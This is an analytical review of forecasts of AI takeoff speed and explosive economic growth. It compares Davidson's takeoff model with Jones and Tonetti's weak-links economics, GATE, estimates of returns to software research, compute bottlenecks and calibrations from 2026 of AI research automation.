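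Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, more machines produce more output, which pays for still more machines, and the process can continue without being held back by a shortage of people. But if even 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

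These forecasts are less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation was actually half as fast, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their projected income gain by 2060 also fell from 19% in the January 2026 draft to 13% two months later.

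Critics have mostly objected to the assumed pace of automation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper it discusses reaches 13%. The post also predicts earlier automation than Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to the weight economists give to weak links. Both explanations are partly right, but the pace of automation matters more for Davidson's forecast. Davidson derives that pace from growth in computing, while Jones and Tonetti take it from history. Their simulations show how little growth to expect if AI resembles earlier automation, but do not test whether it will.

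Measurements of today's economy may not settle σ either. Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that remote work could substitute for in-person work well enough that automating remote work alone might greatly increase output. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that a single elasticity for the whole economy cannot establish whether a bottleneck exists. The same caution applies to economists' low estimates, because no economy has yet had a nearly unlimited supply of one kind of labour.

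### Investment and explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) among the models in which growth can explode. It has the same basic loop as Davidson's model, from investment to automation and back. The main difference is how it determines investment. Davidson chose growth rates for spending by hand and did not model companies' incentives, which he called "a significant weakness" of his report. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides society's output each year between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, to maximize the total value of present and future consumption.

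If AI will soon be able to do most work, the planner has good reason to invest heavily now. Adjustment costs limit the pace of this investment, because expanding chip factories or other capital quickly costs more than doing so slowly. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, which may limit growth even after full automation.

GATE therefore answers one objection to explosive growth, that a sensible society might not choose to invest so much, but it is weaker evidence about what companies will do. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computing automation will need and counts every benefit of research to society. Real investors lack that knowledge, and a company captures only part of the value of its discoveries. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to moderate investment and automation. The model also leaves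 out any productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth rates.

### Newly created tasks

All these models use a fixed list of tasks, but automation has always come with new kinds of work, such as repairing computers. If AI's progress creates valuable tasks that only people can do, automating every task on the 2020 list would still leave work for people, and growth would be slower than the models imply.

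Davidson proposed representing new tasks by lowering ρ, which makes the remaining human work a tighter bottleneck. This gives roughly the right effect on output, but it changes what the model's other parameters mean. The AGI training requirement and the gap refer to a list of tasks weighted by their value in 2020. If ρ stands partly for tasks missing from that list, "100% of tasks" no longer means all the work that limits output. It also means no one can estimate ρ from evidence about existing tasks, such as the studies of labour and capital. A better model would include the new tasks directly, along with how much computing AI needs for each.

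Jones and Tonetti instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach partly because adding an essential task to a model with weak links can reduce output, since one more task can then hold back the rest. They also tried a version in which new goods need new tasks, and found many of the same results. GATE also uses a fixed list of tasks, which Epoch AI acknowledges as a limitation.

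### Supply, investment and deployment

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect later dates than Davidson's. Three concern obstacles outside AI research: lower economic gains from automation, companies' reluctance to hand over critical work, and the supply of chips.

His argument about economic gains challenges the minimum in the task formula. A bank that pays a trader $100,000 a year to earn it $150,000 should replace the trader with a program that earns $140,000 and costs almost nothing to run, even though the program does the job less well. Output on that task then falls, whereas Davidson assumes that AI at least matches the people it replaces. The assumption can still hold if running more copies makes up for the lower quality, but it won't always do so.

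The trader may not find equally valuable work either. Kannegieter cites research on American telephone operators, who were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs ten years after automation than similar workers whose jobs had not changed. He concluded that automating half of all tasks might multiply output by 1.5 instead of 2, leaving less money for chips and research. But in reply to Davidson's comments, he accepted that AI investment can grow without GDP growth if investors devote a larger share of the economy to it. Investors have been doing this since 2023, so slow GDP growth would delay takeoff less than his argument suggests.

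Kannegieter also argued that companies will keep people in charge wherever one serious error could kill people or ruin a reputation. He cited evidence that AI could not reason abstractly, including a best score of 31% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC, but AI's later progress has made that evidence out of date. Legal liability and loss of trust could still keep people working in hospitals and banks long after AI can do the work. A commenter on the review added that workers and the owners of existing equipment might lobby together against replacement. Such delays would slow AI's impact on the economy, but not necessarily capabilities takeoff, which depends on what AI could readily automate.

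The argument about chips concerns Taiwan, where TSMC made around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion would stop hardware progress for about 20 months, until other manufacturers caught up. Forecasters at the time put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. If every invasion caused the full delay, the expected delay would be six to eight months. That would change a median forecast little, but an invasion during a three-year takeoff could lengthen it by more than half.

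### GDP as a measure of takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff often reply that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo expects the point of no return, when people can no longer prevent an AI disaster, to come before world output accelerates. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. In his summary, Davidson expected far less time than the model implies between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to GDP and AI that could kill everyone. He thought the dangerous AI might even come first.

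The economics of weak links supports this reply. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. Large economic gains require AI to automate nearly every link in a chain, but breaking a single link can be enough to cause harm. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to GDP and still let a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI is safe, even if Jones and Tonetti are right about output.

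It would also be poor evidence about how many tasks AI could readily automate. Davidson reckons that to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks, AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output. Estimates of its contribution vary widely. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 0.7 points.

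Even exact figures for 2026 would measure what companies have done with AI, whereas Davidson's milestones concern what they could do with a year's effort. AI's revenue can also understate how much work AI does because, as the history of computers illustrates, a technology's share of spending can fall while its uses multiply when it becomes cheap and plentiful. Revenue can overstate that work if customers are paying for experiments that never replace any labour.

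Davidson's forecast depends partly on whether AI's revenues reflect what it can do, because he relied on those revenues being small when he redrew simulations that implied too much automation by 2023. If AI could already do more than its revenues suggested, he removed too many simulations with wide gaps, and his median takeoff of three years is too short.

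## Whether AI research speeds itself up

In Davidson's simulation, AI's help shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. Some of that effect comes from a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The loop can fade out or speed up, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson measures this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In 2023 he estimated r at about 1.25 from past spending. The equivalent figure for hardware was about 5, but a better chip design helps only after manufacturers build the chips, while developers can use better software almost at once.

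### The threshold

Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers do it:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

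At r = 1.25, the work grows 1.74 times while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, the work grows 2.38 times and each doubling takes about 19% more. The threshold is r = 1. Above it, progress keeps accelerating with no new chips or people, which is a software intelligence explosion. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take the following times:

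| Returns to software research | Change in time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25 | 13% shorter each time | 5.8 months |
| r = 1 | None | 10 months |
| r = 0.8 | 19% longer each time | 24.6 months |

Duplicated work weakens the acceleration. When Davidson varied the model's inputs one at a time, the penalty for parallel research had the third-largest effect on takeoff speed, and the returns to software had the fourth-largest.

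The formula also assumes that each cycle of the feedback loop can become as short as necessary. When r is above 1, the standard equations imply that capabilities approach infinity by a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this cannot happen if building each new generation of AI takes a fixed minimum time, although capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially. Large training runs can take three months or more, so ever-shorter doublings would require developers to improve existing models between runs or make the runs much shorter.

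### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson concluded in 2023 that a software intelligence explosion was more likely than not once AGI existed. He also expected AGI to lead in less than a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argued that developers able to train AGI could also run enough copies of it to multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold. He wrote that software was already doubling roughly every year from human effort alone, so the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less.

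His one-year forecast could hold without an explosion. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.8, software would still improve more than a hundredfold in the first year. Davidson also expected AI to have sped up chip design and production by then. He recognized several possible obstacles, including slow experiments and long training runs. He also recognized that if AGI took less than about 1e28 FLOP to train, there might be too few chips to run a large research workforce.

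The forecast depends on the starting speed, which the 2023 report treats inconsistently. The simulation assumes that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which Davidson called conservative. Starting from that rate, ten times as much research would shorten the first doubling to three months, and ten doublings at r = 1.25 would take about 17 months.

In a more recent paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also calculate a somewhat slower acceleration. They use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Davidson co-wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not an independent check on his view.

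### How fast software improves

Measurements since 2023 favour the faster figure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a doubling of efficiency about every nine months. They give no source for the number, but it is close to other estimates they cite, such as a threefold improvement each year.

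Matching GPT-2 here means predicting text equally well after the first stage of training. The measure therefore leaves out gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason, and any improvement that helps only larger models. One estimate for the whole process is a tenfold improvement each year.

In the simple calculation of takeoff from human investment, replacing Davidson's 31% annual software growth with the nine-month doubling raises total growth from 0.4 to about 0.67 orders of magnitude a year. The slower 3 orders of magnitude of the gap would then take about 4.5 years instead of 7.5.

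Faster software progress does not necessarily mean a higher r. Davidson's r of 1.25 and his 2.5-year doubling time imply that research effort was growing by about 22% a year. At that rate, a nine-month doubling time would put r above 4. But staff numbers at leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022, which puts r at about 1.1. The companies got much faster progress by putting in much more effort, so the new measurements are clearer evidence for a shorter takeoff than for a self-sustaining explosion.

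### Computing for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need scarce chips. If computing and research labour are strong complements, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. The 2023 model includes this limit, but Davidson had little evidence about its strength.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compiled staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training runs for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated how strongly the companies shifted from staff towards computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A stronger shift implies a higher σ.

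When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing alike, they estimated that σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing can substitute for each other, was 2.58. At that value, researchers could easily make up for scarce computing. Their second estimate instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs that a company could afford. Those experiments have become more expensive as training runs have grown, and this estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. If σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

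The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, but the second version depends on how that number changed. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

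Davidson had answered the general objection a few months earlier in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group he joined after Open Philanthropy. If labour and computing have equal weight in research, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on today's chips could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum speed-up is between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI researchers had used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, which limits progress to about 6 times the current pace.

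Davidson thought a maximum below 10 was implausible. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. The economic estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He favoured a ρ between −0.2 and 0. With those values, a shortage of computing power would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion after a few orders of magnitude.

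He also argued that researchers might learn enough from small experiments, and that the number of large experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous decade without slowing software progress. The second argument is weaker because training runs grew rapidly throughout that decade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on larger scale.

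Such algorithms shorten takeoff while computing power keeps growing, but they make an explosion less likely if the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found such algorithms because they expected more computing power, and might find different ones if the supply stopped growing, which could still allow an explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that the net effect is unclear, since earlier studies underestimated software progress but also ignored its dependence on scale.

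In 2025 Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defined as a gain of at least 5 orders of magnitude in effective compute in under a year without more hardware. The outcome he considered more likely than not in 2023 was less demanding, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean he had become more sceptical.

### Davidson's later models

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, separates the software loop from the rest of the 2023 model. Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already automated all AI research and ask whether software progress would then accelerate with no additional hardware. They replace the single estimate of r, 1.25, with a range of 1 to 4. They also set ρ at zero, which leaves no ceiling on the speed of research. Davidson wrote soon afterwards in the Forethought note that zero was probably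 a bit too high.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated the size of the acceleration. Their answer depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how far software is from its physical limits, and r. Their central value for r was 1.2, almost the same as in 2023, but their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6. They found a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. This estimate gives the 2023 forecast about superintelligence a more explicit basis. In their model, the explosion also ends eventually, because efficiency cannot improve forever.

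The third paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, brings back the economic loops, in which AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data. The 2023 simulation already contained most of these links, but users could see their combined effect only by running it. The new paper derives a general test for accelerating growth from the combined strength of all the links. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues work out, growth accelerates when the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and two economic loops with 0.2 each would total 1.1, so together they would accelerate growth even though no single loop would be strong enough.

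An explosion could therefore happen even if software research alone could not cause one, though the economic loops would take longer because they involve building chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper also finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This weakens the argument from weak links, provided AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly.

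The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects faster progress. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI research leads to superintelligence in 2027, whereas Davidson's median for full automation alone was 2043. The group emphasizes superhuman "research taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which partly addresses the objection about scarce computing. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times, although eight people's guesses about human colleagues are weak evidence for what superhuman AI could do.

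### Two calibrations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the software loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore be at least 0.15 for progress to sustain itself. If each point made research 15% more productive, 4.5 points would nearly double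 research effort, which is roughly what the next doubling of efficiency requires.

To estimate the actual gain per point, they used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed AI gave engineers little or no help at the time of the first release. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made engineers more than nine times as productive.

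Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% gain per point is an average, and they believe the gain is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would have been 19%. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but weak evidence about the latest models.

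They also warn that the acceleration might be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without improving as fast at other work. In Davidson's model, more effective compute always brings AI closer to automating every cognitive task. If the acceleration were narrow, this would no longer hold, and takeoff could remain slow while AI research advanced quickly.

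Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

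For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of algorithmic progress, giving most attention to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. He divided the result by growth in research staff to get returns of 1.07. For capability, he used measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45.

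He then drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the return for efficiency fell short in 37%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

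The two calibrations use almost the same returns to research, 1 and 1.07, but their conclusions differ because they concern different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has added enough to research so far, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if current trends continued until AI did nearly everything. The feedback loop could easily be too weak to accelerate progress now but become strong enough later.

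### How much research AI does

The AI companies' own figures show rapid automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with people supervising only at a high level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues also quote an OpenAI statement that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models.

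Anthropic's figures offer a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. They imply that the human share of the work fell from 99% to 74% in five months. That is about a quarter as fast as Tadepalli's inputs imply, and using this slower rate instead would reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to just under 1. The comparison is loose because companies may be slow to hand over work that AI could already do, and five months is a short period. Still, it suggests that capability may be a tighter limit than Tadepalli found.

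AI could also do a large share of the research work without producing a large share of the progress. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human experts achieve about a 1% speedup for every $2,500 of their time. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more copies of current AI soon yields little.

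AI is also much better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in tests the developers published, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. AI is getting better at deciding what to do next. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think AI may keep making measurable improvements to algorithms while remaining worse at major breakthroughs. In that case the pace of AI research would depend on people's ideas, and the loop would speed up takeoff much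 less than one would expect from the companies' figures.
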